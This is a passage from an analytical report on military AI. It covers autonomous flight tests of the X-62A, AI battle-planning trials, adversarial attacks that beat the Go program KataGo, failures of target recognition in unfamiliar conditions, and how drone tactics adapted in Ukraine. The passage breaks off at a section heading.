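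Late in 2025 the X-62A moved on to missile evasion. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the aircraft received a simulated warning of an incoming surface-to-air missile and that the AI flew the escape itself. The crew remained ready to take over. Lockheed Martin announced the tests in February 2026. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* reports that students at the Air Force's test pilot school helped define the threat and that the AI trained on billions of simulated missions within hours.

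Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports over 100 test points and says that engineers could develop and test an update within hours. It presents the results as proof that the behaviour carries over from simulation to reality, which is right for the aircraft because it really flew. But the missile was simulated, so its ability to follow the aircraft depended on the programmers' assumptions. An enemy missile that turned harder, or ignored a manoeuvre that fooled the simulated one, would be new to the policy.

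In August 2026 the programme partly answered the objection about perfect information. AIN's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-controlled Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that, over eight flights, an AI agent intercepted a piloted T-38 training jet using targeting data from an operational sensor. The agent had to steer the X-62A into a good position for an attack. This is easier than winning a dogfight, but in 2020 the simulator had given the agents the other aircraft's exact position.

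### AI and human battle plans

The US Air Force has also compared people and software at planning, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). For the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six industry teams and one Air Force team built planning tools, which American, Canadian and British officers and other operators tried out in a simulated war. Their tasks included arranging a long-range strike, managing jamming and radio use, handling space and cyber problems, and moving aircraft to other bases.

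For each problem, a tool proposed courses of action that took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's results:

| | Time to produce plans | Share of plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tools |

The gap in speed is so large that most doubts about the method wouldn't change the conclusion. The gap in quality is harder to interpret, because the table compares the best tools with typical people. Henley doesn't say how many participants or plans there were, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so people entered its effects by hand. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as about "80% solutions" that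 gave the operators a good place to start.

Machines compared less well with people in the second DASH, a month earlier. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, but U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that they were only about as accurate as people. In one case only 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, though the Air Force says that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 6,000 plans were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and a person checking all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiastic announcement with the more measured view of an official who stressed the need for a person to decide.

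In DASH, unlike in the dogfights, the software wrote plans and people chose between them. The Air Force doesn't say that the tools learned by trial and error, and some may have used language models. A commander who picks one of five plans has made a tactical decision, even without having thought of any of them, if there is time to understand the choice.

### How a machine found a weakness in KataGo

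The dogfights and planning experiments did not test a learned policy against an opponent who deliberately looks for its weaknesses. Researchers have studied this most closely in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human professional.

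In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The researchers could run a copy of KataGo on any position but could not look at its weights. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

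The adversary first learned a tactic that worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games, and its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

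Another adversary, trained against the repaired version of the Go program KataGo, found a much deeper fault. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

Searching longer before each move reduced KataGo's losses to the adversary but did not prevent them. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where it is much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the adversary. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

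Yet the adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo's excellent average performance hid a terrible worst case, as can happen with a target recogniser, even though KataGo had trained entirely by playing against an opponent.

### How people used the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then used the attack himself, without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later used the same idea against several other Go programs.

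A machine found the weakness, so this was only partly a victory for human adaptability. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals had used it to practise and analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. People were better at transferring the attack. Pelrine grasped the principle from a set of games and applied it to other programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, against which the adversary itself won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games respectively.

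### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new KataGo, which examined only 32 positions per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. The adversary found a variation of the same attack and won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

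Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own method of training on prepared positions, which had continued since the earlier study. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and a version of KataGo learned to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that handles distant parts of the board differently from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

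| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
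| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% | – |

The defences made attacks require more resources, and the long-ring attack's success rate fell to 4 per cent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. Training also protected the programs well against any particular attack that stayed the same, but it did not teach them to defend against rings in general. They treated each variation almost as a new problem, although to a person the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

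The result for the vision transformer makes KataGo's type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it plays badly. Heron's league of 102 different agents was meant to avoid this problem, and both Go studies recommend research on training against varied groups of opponents. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so better protection may depend on finding attacks with less computing.

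The latest KataGo network in these results dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues also think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest letting the program update itself while an opponent is still searching for a weakness. Adapting during the contest in this way would bring back the danger that an opponent deliberately teaches the program the wrong lesson.

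### How far the games resemble combat

Go should favour the defender, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and each turn allows only a limited number of moves. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder in more open settings. An enemy can behave strangely in many more ways on a battlefield than on a Go board.

But the attacker had advantages in Go that an enemy might lack. It could play against an exact copy of its victim as often as it liked, and losing did it no harm. An enemy air force would need a captured or stolen copy of the policy and a good simulator, or it would have to learn from real fights in which it lost aircraft. Pelrine's success suggests that recordings can be enough once somebody understands the weakness, but a machine had discovered the weakness he studied.

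Such an attack is also risky to use. The adversary lost to human amateurs because its strategy was bad against every opponent except programs with the weakness it exploited. A pilot who tried a similarly odd manoeuvre would need to be confident that the vulnerable software was flying the aircraft ahead. If a person was flying it, the manoeuvre could be fatal. An air force that mixed human pilots with several different learned policies would make it harder to tell which opponent the pilot faced.

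The dogfights have the opposite limitation, because they tested Falco against one skilled person who had five attempts. The ring adversary, by comparison, trained for the equivalent of over 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. Banger's failure to find a weakness in ten minutes is therefore weak evidence that Falco had none, especially since Lockheed Martin's agent won four of its twenty fights with Falco.

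KataGo's confidence is the most worrying part for a weapon with a fixed policy. A machine that calculates it is winning has no basis for breaking off, asking for help or switching methods, and every aircraft with the same software would make the same mistake.

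## How target recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions

Target recognition software can report high confidence when it is wrong, as the Go program KataGo did when it put its chances of winning above 99 per cent in games it was about to lose. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program that was right about a quarter of the time after a change of sensor and viewing angle, while its confidence stayed at 90 per cent. A weapon that attacks whenever its confidence score passes a set threshold has no protection against this kind of error.

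### From pixels to a confidence score

A digital greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a grid of 10,000 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides an image classifier $f$ into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a head $\omega$, so that $f=\omega\circ\Phi$. Suppose the classifier has to sort pictures into tanks, lorries and cars.

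1. The feature extractor, a network of many layers, turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers called features. Early layers respond to edges and patches of light, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels or a long thin tube. Nobody chooses the features. Training settles on whatever helps to separate the labelled examples.
2. The head multiplies the features by weights and adds them up, which gives one raw score $z_k$ for each label.
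3. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

4. The software outputs the label with the largest $p_k$, and gives that $p_k$ as its confidence.

If a picture of a tank gets raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for car, the confidence in "tank" is $54.6/(54.6+2.7+1)$, or about 94 per cent.

Most military systems need a detector, which must also find objects in a larger scene. It runs a similar calculation on many parts of the picture and discards any result below a threshold. A detector can therefore mislabel an object or miss it.

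### Why the score can stay high

Softmax depends only on the differences between the labels' scores. Suppose a combine harvester drives into view, and the classifier was never trained on one. The harvester's unloading pipe looks a little like a gun barrel. The raw scores are 2 for tank, −1 for lorry and −2 for car. Each is 2 lower than for the real tank, so there is less evidence for every label. But the differences between the scores have not changed, so the classifier still labels the harvester a tank with 94 per cent confidence.

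An unfamiliar image can even raise the classifier's confidence. Suppose glare doubles the value of every feature in the tank picture, which doubles the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0. This raises confidence to 99.7 per cent. Confidence grows with an image's distance from the boundary between two labels, and there may be large regions on both sides of that boundary that contain no training images.

The features a network relies on may also be misleading. If nearly all the tanks in training stood on sand, the network may have learned to treat sand as evidence of a tank. Liu and colleagues class this as a spurious correlation, a link in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere.

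Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers, so that among all images with a confidence of $c$, a share $c$ have the right label:

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$$

They can measure this on test images and correct the scores, but the correction holds only for images like the ones they tested.

### The Air Force program

The general was Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well at first, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right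 90 per cent of the time.

A commander who acted on 20 identifications of that kind would expect two mistakes and get about fifteen.

The figures are round numbers from a talk. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change lowered the score. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test of experimental software.

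Simpson reasonably blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data rather than the algorithm, but the right data may not exist. Carmakers can photograph pedestrians from every side, whereas pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce and mostly show them from above. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones. Missy Cummings, who proposed dividing work between people and machines according to how uncertain the work is, attributes such brittleness to training sets with too many images from one angle.

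### Maven, soldiers and snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses software to find military equipment in drone and satellite images. It is not a weapon, since people review its findings and authorise any attack. The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg article, whose figures other outlets have repeated. According to Nordot, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven closer to 60 per cent, but Maven drops to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the article, gives the same 84 and 60 per cent for objects in general rather than tanks. It describes the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that used Maven in live-fire exercises.

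Neither summary reports how accurately soldiers identified targets in snow. Snow hides tracks and outlines from people too, so soldiers presumably did worse. If their accuracy had halved, as Maven's did, they would still have been right 42 per cent of the time, and they would have had to lose almost two-thirds of their accuracy to fall to Maven's level in snow.

It is also unclear whether "correctly identify" refers to the share of real tanks that Maven found or the share of its "tank" labels that were right. If the first share is low, Maven missed tanks, and if the second is low, a weapon acting on the labels would attack other things.

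According to the second summary, a likely cause is that Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts. Maven's first field trials, in the Middle East in December 2017, fit this explanation. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* recounts that within a week the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. But those were different objects seen through a different sensor, so the gap between 80 and 60 per cent doesn't measure how much accuracy the software loses outside the desert.

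These problems were already known. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US think tank SCSP, describes how early recognition software proved sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, which strengthened a belief among intelligence staff that only people could interpret complicated scenes. Maven's users were more forgiving. In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave the system a "C" and said he would welcome anything better (AFCEA, 2024). Software that is right 60 per cent of the time can be worth having if it searches thousands of images quickly and a person checks the results, but nobody could check them if the same software were in a munition with no radio link.

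### The Marines and the cardboard box

In the Marines' exercise that West and colleagues describe, the software failed to detect people rather than mislabelling them. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from a book by Paul Scharre, who writes about AI and war. DARPA was developing a system to warn a squad when people approached through a city. For six days Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one carried a stripped fir tree in front of him.

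These tricks exploited different weaknesses. The somersaulting Marines were in full view, so a detector with more varied training could have found them. The box hid the people inside it, so no detector that looks only for human shapes could have found them. A sentry would probably have stopped the box, because boxes don't normally cross open ground. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, also recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Nobody gave a human sentry the same test, but a sentry's job is to notice anything odd, a much broader task than finding people who walk.

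Eight attempts is a small sample. A system that could catch 30 per cent of such approaches would still miss all eight about 6 per cent of the time ($0.7^8$). The training set was also small, at six days with one squad, and retraining would probably have dealt with these particular tricks by the next day. Scharre says the result doesn't reflect what AI could do by 2023, but he thinks the difficulty will last because opponents will keep inventing new tricks.

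### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. By October 2024 the Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures. Ukraine was starting to use such missiles at about that time. Some observers thought the tyres might give a little physical protection against drones, but Russia had also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac beside the real ones, which would make little sense as physical protection.

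The War Zone presents its explanation as confirmed by the US military, citing remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a public event in September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore says that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above if you put tyres on its wings. Moore calls this a "classic unclassified example" and, in that passage, doesn't mention Russia or any weapon that tyres had fooled. Moore's statement is good evidence that tyres can confuse vision software, but it doesn't establish that they ever saved a bomber.

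In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Olenya and three other bases with 117 small drones launched from lorries parked nearby. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that they hit more than 40 aircraft. People flew the drones by video over Russian mobile phone networks, and there is no public confirmation that any drone attacked autonomously. Recognition software may have helped the operators aim at weak points. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that "AI" in attack drones often means a simple algorithm trained on very specific data. In this case the training images probably came from old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, so few would have shown wings with tyres on them. An operator watching the video could still easily recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings.

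### What fools people

People are good at recognising familiar things when their surface changes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles, which performs poorly on paintings of them, although people recognise the painted objects easily. The tyres are a similar case.

People do less well against disguises designed for human eyes. Armies painted their tanks white for winter and built dummy tanks long before target-recognition software existed. Machines may have an advantage here, because they can combine ordinary pictures with radar and infrared, in which a dummy may look wrong. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be a waste of money, because algorithms had become so advanced that an enemy would dismiss it at once. He wanted decoys that also imitate a real aircraft's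 signals and daily routine. His claim about enemy algorithms was a guess, and The War Zone, which quotes it, gives no test results.

People also make mistakes that no tank recogniser could prevent, such as misjudging who someone is. According to Lawfare, four months before Simpson's remarks, a US strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, whom US forces had misidentified.

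### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Vision software has improved since Bloomberg's article, so the Maven figures are probably out of date. Public accounts of newer military systems tend to describe training and give warnings, but seldom report accuracy in bad conditions. In December 2025, ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* described a US Army unit that had spent a week teaching software to recognise tanks, using old vehicles that serve as targets on a firing range. A week is fast, but rusting hulks may be poor models for crewed tanks under camouflage nets, and training on hulks could make software more likely to waste munitions on wrecks.

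Specialists inside the US government remain cautious. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) warns that a recognition system that excels in clear weather might fail in fog or against camouflage. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, call AI algorithms "often surprisingly brittle" in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Neither paper supports its claim with a new measurement of target recognition.

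A recent measurement has to come from outside the military. In the 2026 tests on simulated robot arms, a strong policy failed most of the time when the camera was out of position, even after retraining. Grasping a tin is a different task from labelling a vehicle, but the change in camera position resembles the change that made the Air Force's program fail, and it was still a serious problem five years later.

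Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. One of them, Aero Center, said it does this to protect civilians. Companies have an interest in saying so publicly, but their statements are still informative because they know better than outsiders how often their software is wrong.

### When targets become rare

A detector's alarms are less reliable when targets are rare, as in the earlier example of tanks and lorries. If a detector that catches 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects examines 1,000 objects in each of two places, false alarms will probably make up a larger share of its alarms in the place with fewer targets.

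| | Targets are 20% of objects | Targets are 1% of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 190 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 16 | 19.8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 92% | 32% |

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that an object is a target by $0.95/0.02=47.5$ in either location. This raises the odds from 1:4 to about 12:1 in the first location, but only from 1:99 to about 1:2 in the second. For 92 per cent of its alarms to be correct in the second location, as in the first, the detector would have to flag about 0.08 per cent of non-targets instead of 2 per cent, or about 25 times fewer.

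A confidence score contains the training mix in the same way. If $\pi$ is the share of targets, and the score was calibrated in training, engineers can correct it for a new place by

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}}=\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}.$$

Correcting for the shares in the table reduces a score of 92 per cent to 32 per cent. The correction is easy if $\pi_{\text{use}}$ is known.

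In a battle, that share can change within an hour, partly because of the attack itself. Suppose that munitions destroy 190 of the 200 targets at the first location and that the detector somehow ignores the wrecks, leaving ten targets among 810 objects. The next wave of munitions would raise 9.5 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so only 37 per cent of its alarms would be right. A more successful first wave therefore makes the second more dangerous to everyone else in the area.

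People with the same error rates as the software would have the same share of false alarms. But a soldier who has heard on the radio that the tank column is gone can require stronger evidence before firing. Software can do this too if someone gives it that information or if it keeps a reliable count of targets.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs that are unlike a system's training data. The simplest method treats any result with a low confidence score as unreliable. It would not have caught the errors in the Air Force's program, because those wrong answers had high scores.

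A better method recovers what softmax throws away, which is the overall level of the raw scores:

$$S(x)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$S$ is about 4.1 for the tank in the earlier example and about 2.1 for the harvester, although both had a confidence of 94 per cent. If engineers set the minimum at 3, the system flags the harvester. But the tank picture with glare has an $S$ of 8, so it passes.

Another method compares an image's features with those of stored training images and measures the distance to the nearest one:

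$$d(x)=\min_i\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_i)\rVert$$

Measuring how far an image's features are from those of other images would probably flag the glare, because doubling the feature values moves the image far from the others. It could miss a harvester if the network had never learned a feature that distinguishes an unloading pipe from a gun barrel, because the two would then have the same feature values.

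Every method needs a limit for when to give a warning, and setting it is a compromise between missing unfamiliar images and giving false warnings on familiar ones. A common approach is to accept false warnings on a fixed share of familiar images, for example 5 per cent. On a mission that passes 200 ordinary vehicles, this means about ten false warnings. Using two methods together catches more unfamiliar images but also gives more false warnings.

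The following table applies this reasoning to the kinds of change in this section.

| What has changed | Would a check on the image raise a warning? |
|---|---|
| Snow, glare or a new viewing angle | Often, because the features shift |
| Tyres on a wing | Perhaps, if the tyres change the features enough |
| A person under a box | Only if the system checks the whole scene, since the detector has found no object to check |
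| A convincing dummy tank | No, because it looks like the training images |
| A captured tank with a new crew | No, because the image is perfectly ordinary |
| Targets have become rare | No, though a count of alarms over time might reveal it |

Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also fail in conditions that its training images cover. Engineers usually tune a model for the best overall score, and the model that scores best may never have learned to recognise one particular object. Hodge and colleagues count that object as out of distribution for the model. A check that measures distance from the training data would tend to miss this problem, because the training set includes pictures of the object.

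Enemies can make recognition harder still by disguising targets. A disguise has to fool both the recogniser and the check, which is harder than fooling one of them. But Go programs with special defences still lost to new variations of an old attack, so a check that catches today's disguises may not catch later ones.

### What the weapon does after a warning

Hodge and colleagues want designers to settle in advance how a system will respond to a warning, beginning with its immediate action. The usefulness of the warning depends on what actions are available. Let $L_w$ be the harm of attacking the wrong object, $L_m$ the harm of letting a real target go, and $p$ the probability that the object is a target. Attacking does less expected harm than holding back only if

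$$p>\frac{L_w}{L_w+L_m}.$$

In the example of the munition hunting tanks in a farming valley, hitting a harvester and its driver might be 20 times as bad as letting one tank pass, so the munition should attack only if $p$ is above 95 per cent. After a warning, nobody can rely on the classifier's score, and the true probability could be anything, perhaps around 50 per cent. The munition should then hold back, which it can do safely by searching elsewhere until its time runs out and then destroying itself over an empty field.

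When an unknown object is approaching a ship at 300 metres a second, holding fire may be the worse mistake. If losing the ship is 20 times as bad as shooting down the wrong thing, the crew should fire whenever $p$, the probability that the object is a threat, is above 5 per cent. At 50 per cent they should fire with or without a warning, because they have no safe option to fall back on. The warning might still be useful to the engineers afterwards.

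A missile in its last few seconds may be able to steer away, but only if its designers built in that option and there is open ground within reach. Kapusta and colleagues list making sure that a system "fails safely if required" under battlefield conditions among the critical challenges of military AI. Browne and Bailey would require a fallback or a "kill switch" in case the AI misbehaves. The obvious fallback is to hand the decision to a person, but this works only if the radio link survives and the operator has time to look. Jamming cuts that link in the battles for which armies want autonomous weapons.

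An enemy can also exploit a safe fallback. If a tank crew learns which odd additions to a turret set off the warning, it doesn't need to fool the recogniser, because any munition that detects the tank won't attack. The farmers in the valley are no worse off, but the brigade has lost munitions it was counting on, and its commander will be under pressure to raise the limit or turn the warning off.

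## Who adapted in the war in Ukraine, and how fast

People devised almost every publicly known change of method in the drone war in Ukraine. Software carried out many of these changes, and it now steers a drone into a moving lorry better than most pilots can. But when jamming or camouflage defeated a method, soldiers noticed and engineers looked for an answer. The war is good evidence of how fast people and software adapt between engagements, but much weaker evidence about machines that adapt alone, because the two sides have barely tried them.

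### From radio control to terminal guidance

In 2022, the first year of the full-scale war, both sides relied on commercial quadcopters that were easy to jam because they received commands by radio on a standard frequency. The problem was obvious to operators because their drones stopped responding. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, operators of the Chinese-made Mavic had new firmware within months that let them change frequency. The firmware only added channels, and a person still chose which one to use.

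The American company Skydio took longer to adapt. The US military requirements for its X2 drone were based on places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare, so the X2 used fixed frequencies and did badly in Ukraine in 2022. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a drone that resists jamming. The company had warned of the weakness beforehand, so the delay came from developing the solution.

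The contest then moved to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023 most FPV drones used two main radio bands. By 2025 they used a much wider range of frequencies, and many had switched from analogue links to digital ones that hop between frequencies. Russia needed far more jammers to cover that range, and gaps in coverage remained along the front.

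Some drones change frequency without help. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone, scans for a clear frequency and switches to it when its current one is jammed. In West and colleagues' terms, this is flexibility rather than adaptation, but it is the closest thing in these accounts to a drone that responds to a countermeasure by itself.

Changing frequency helps less near the target, where an FPV pilot most needs the link, because small jammers protect valuable vehicles and positions within a few hundred metres. Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last stretch without the link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US think tank, says both sides were seriously working on it by mid-2023. Wagstaff (2023) reported in *New Model Army* that by December 2023 Ukrainian programmers had a tool that kept a drone locked on its target despite jamming.

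CSIS saw a demonstration of one such system, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot finds a lorry in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the lorry. One algorithm then tracks the lorry while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the lorry's outline. The module cost between $50 and $100. It adapts to the lorry's turns, but it does not choose the lorry or change how it tracks, so the weapon is semi-autonomous.

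Terminal guidance took about two years to go from early development to mass use. Molloy describes innovation cycles measured in weeks, but that pace fits smaller changes, such as a new frequency or circuit board. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024, but ordered only 10,000 in a year when it built nearly two million drones. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team for six months from late 2024, left disillusioned, partly because jamming stopped so many of the drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of the technology to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range drones.

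Engineers also found an answer to jamming that needs no AI. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands and the video where jamming can't reach them. The pilot can see the target and call off the attack until impact, whereas a pilot using terminal guidance may lose that ability as soon as the drone has locked on.

| Dates | What stopped working | Who noticed | Who devised the answer | What the software did | Time taken |
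|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Quadcopters on a standard frequency | Operators | Programmers | Offered other frequencies | Months |
| 2023–2025 | FPV drones on two main bands | Pilots | Drone makers and units | Hopped between frequencies | One to two years, in many small steps |
| 2023–2025 | Radio control near the target | Pilots | Software companies | Tracked a target that the pilot had chosen | About two years to mass use |
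| By mid-2026 | Radio control in general | Pilots | Engineers | Nothing new, since a cable carried the signal | Not stated |
| Spring to June 2026 | Jamming as a defence for Russian lorries | Russian troops | Russian forces, with paint | Nothing | Two to three months |
| From June 2026 | Recognition of painted lorries | Ukrainian forces | Ukrainian developers | Learned from new images, if they retrained it | Not disclosed |

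### What the hit rates compare

The CSIS study gives hit rates of 10 to 20 per cent for drones without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with it. These figures are often repeated as the hit rates of new pilots without and with AI, but the study does not attribute the lower rate to new pilots.

Both figures are estimates from interviews. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were right, but the study gives no count of flights, and some of the companies sell the guidance. The study reports that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate of those pilots.

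CSIS summarises the gain in hit rate as three to four times. That is correct for a starting rate of 20 per cent, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent would be sevenfold. The study also says that one or two guided drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. This follows from the same hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence. On average, a unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 per cent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

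A hit in these figures can mean a strike within what operators call a "reasonable" radius. The drone will probably reach the tank but may miss its weak points and disable it without destroying it. A skilled pilot with a working link may do more damage per hit.

Even so, a large gain is plausible, because terminal guidance removes several physical obstacles. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres, so the pilot is steering at a place the lorry has already left. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. Software on board has neither problem, so its advantage in the last stretch has little to do with judgement.

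The claim grew as others repeated it. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that Ukraine wanted at least half of its new drones to have AI guidance, and described this as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half the drones in a fleet became four times as likely to hit, the fleet would score 2.5 times as many hits. A twelvefold gain would also require nearly five times as many drones.

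The interviews also took place when only about one drone in 200 had the new guidance. Russian troops had seen little of it and had little reason to prepare for it, so the 70 to 80 per cent hit rate applies to an enemy who had not yet adapted.

### Operators as a scarce resource

Armies also want autonomy because it puts fewer soldiers at risk. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found that Ukrainian officers and manufacturers share the aim of taking soldiers out of direct combat. Drone pilots risk being found and attacked. A unit that hits its target with one or two drones, where it once needed eight or nine, gives the enemy less time to find and attack its pilots.

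A dead or wounded pilot is also slow to replace. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, whereas soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Meduza points out that every ordinary drone needs at least one operator, and that drone units take trained people whom armies already short of infantry can't easily spare. Neither source gives a figure for operators killed, so it is hard to say how much of the demand for autonomy comes from losses and how much from the time it takes to train pilots.

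Terminal guidance only partly solves this, since someone still has to fly the drone to within sight of a target. An autonomous weapon that searches for its own targets would let the crew launch it and leave. The shortage that led armies to semi-autonomous drones therefore also gives them a reason to adopt fully autonomous ones.

### Striped lorries

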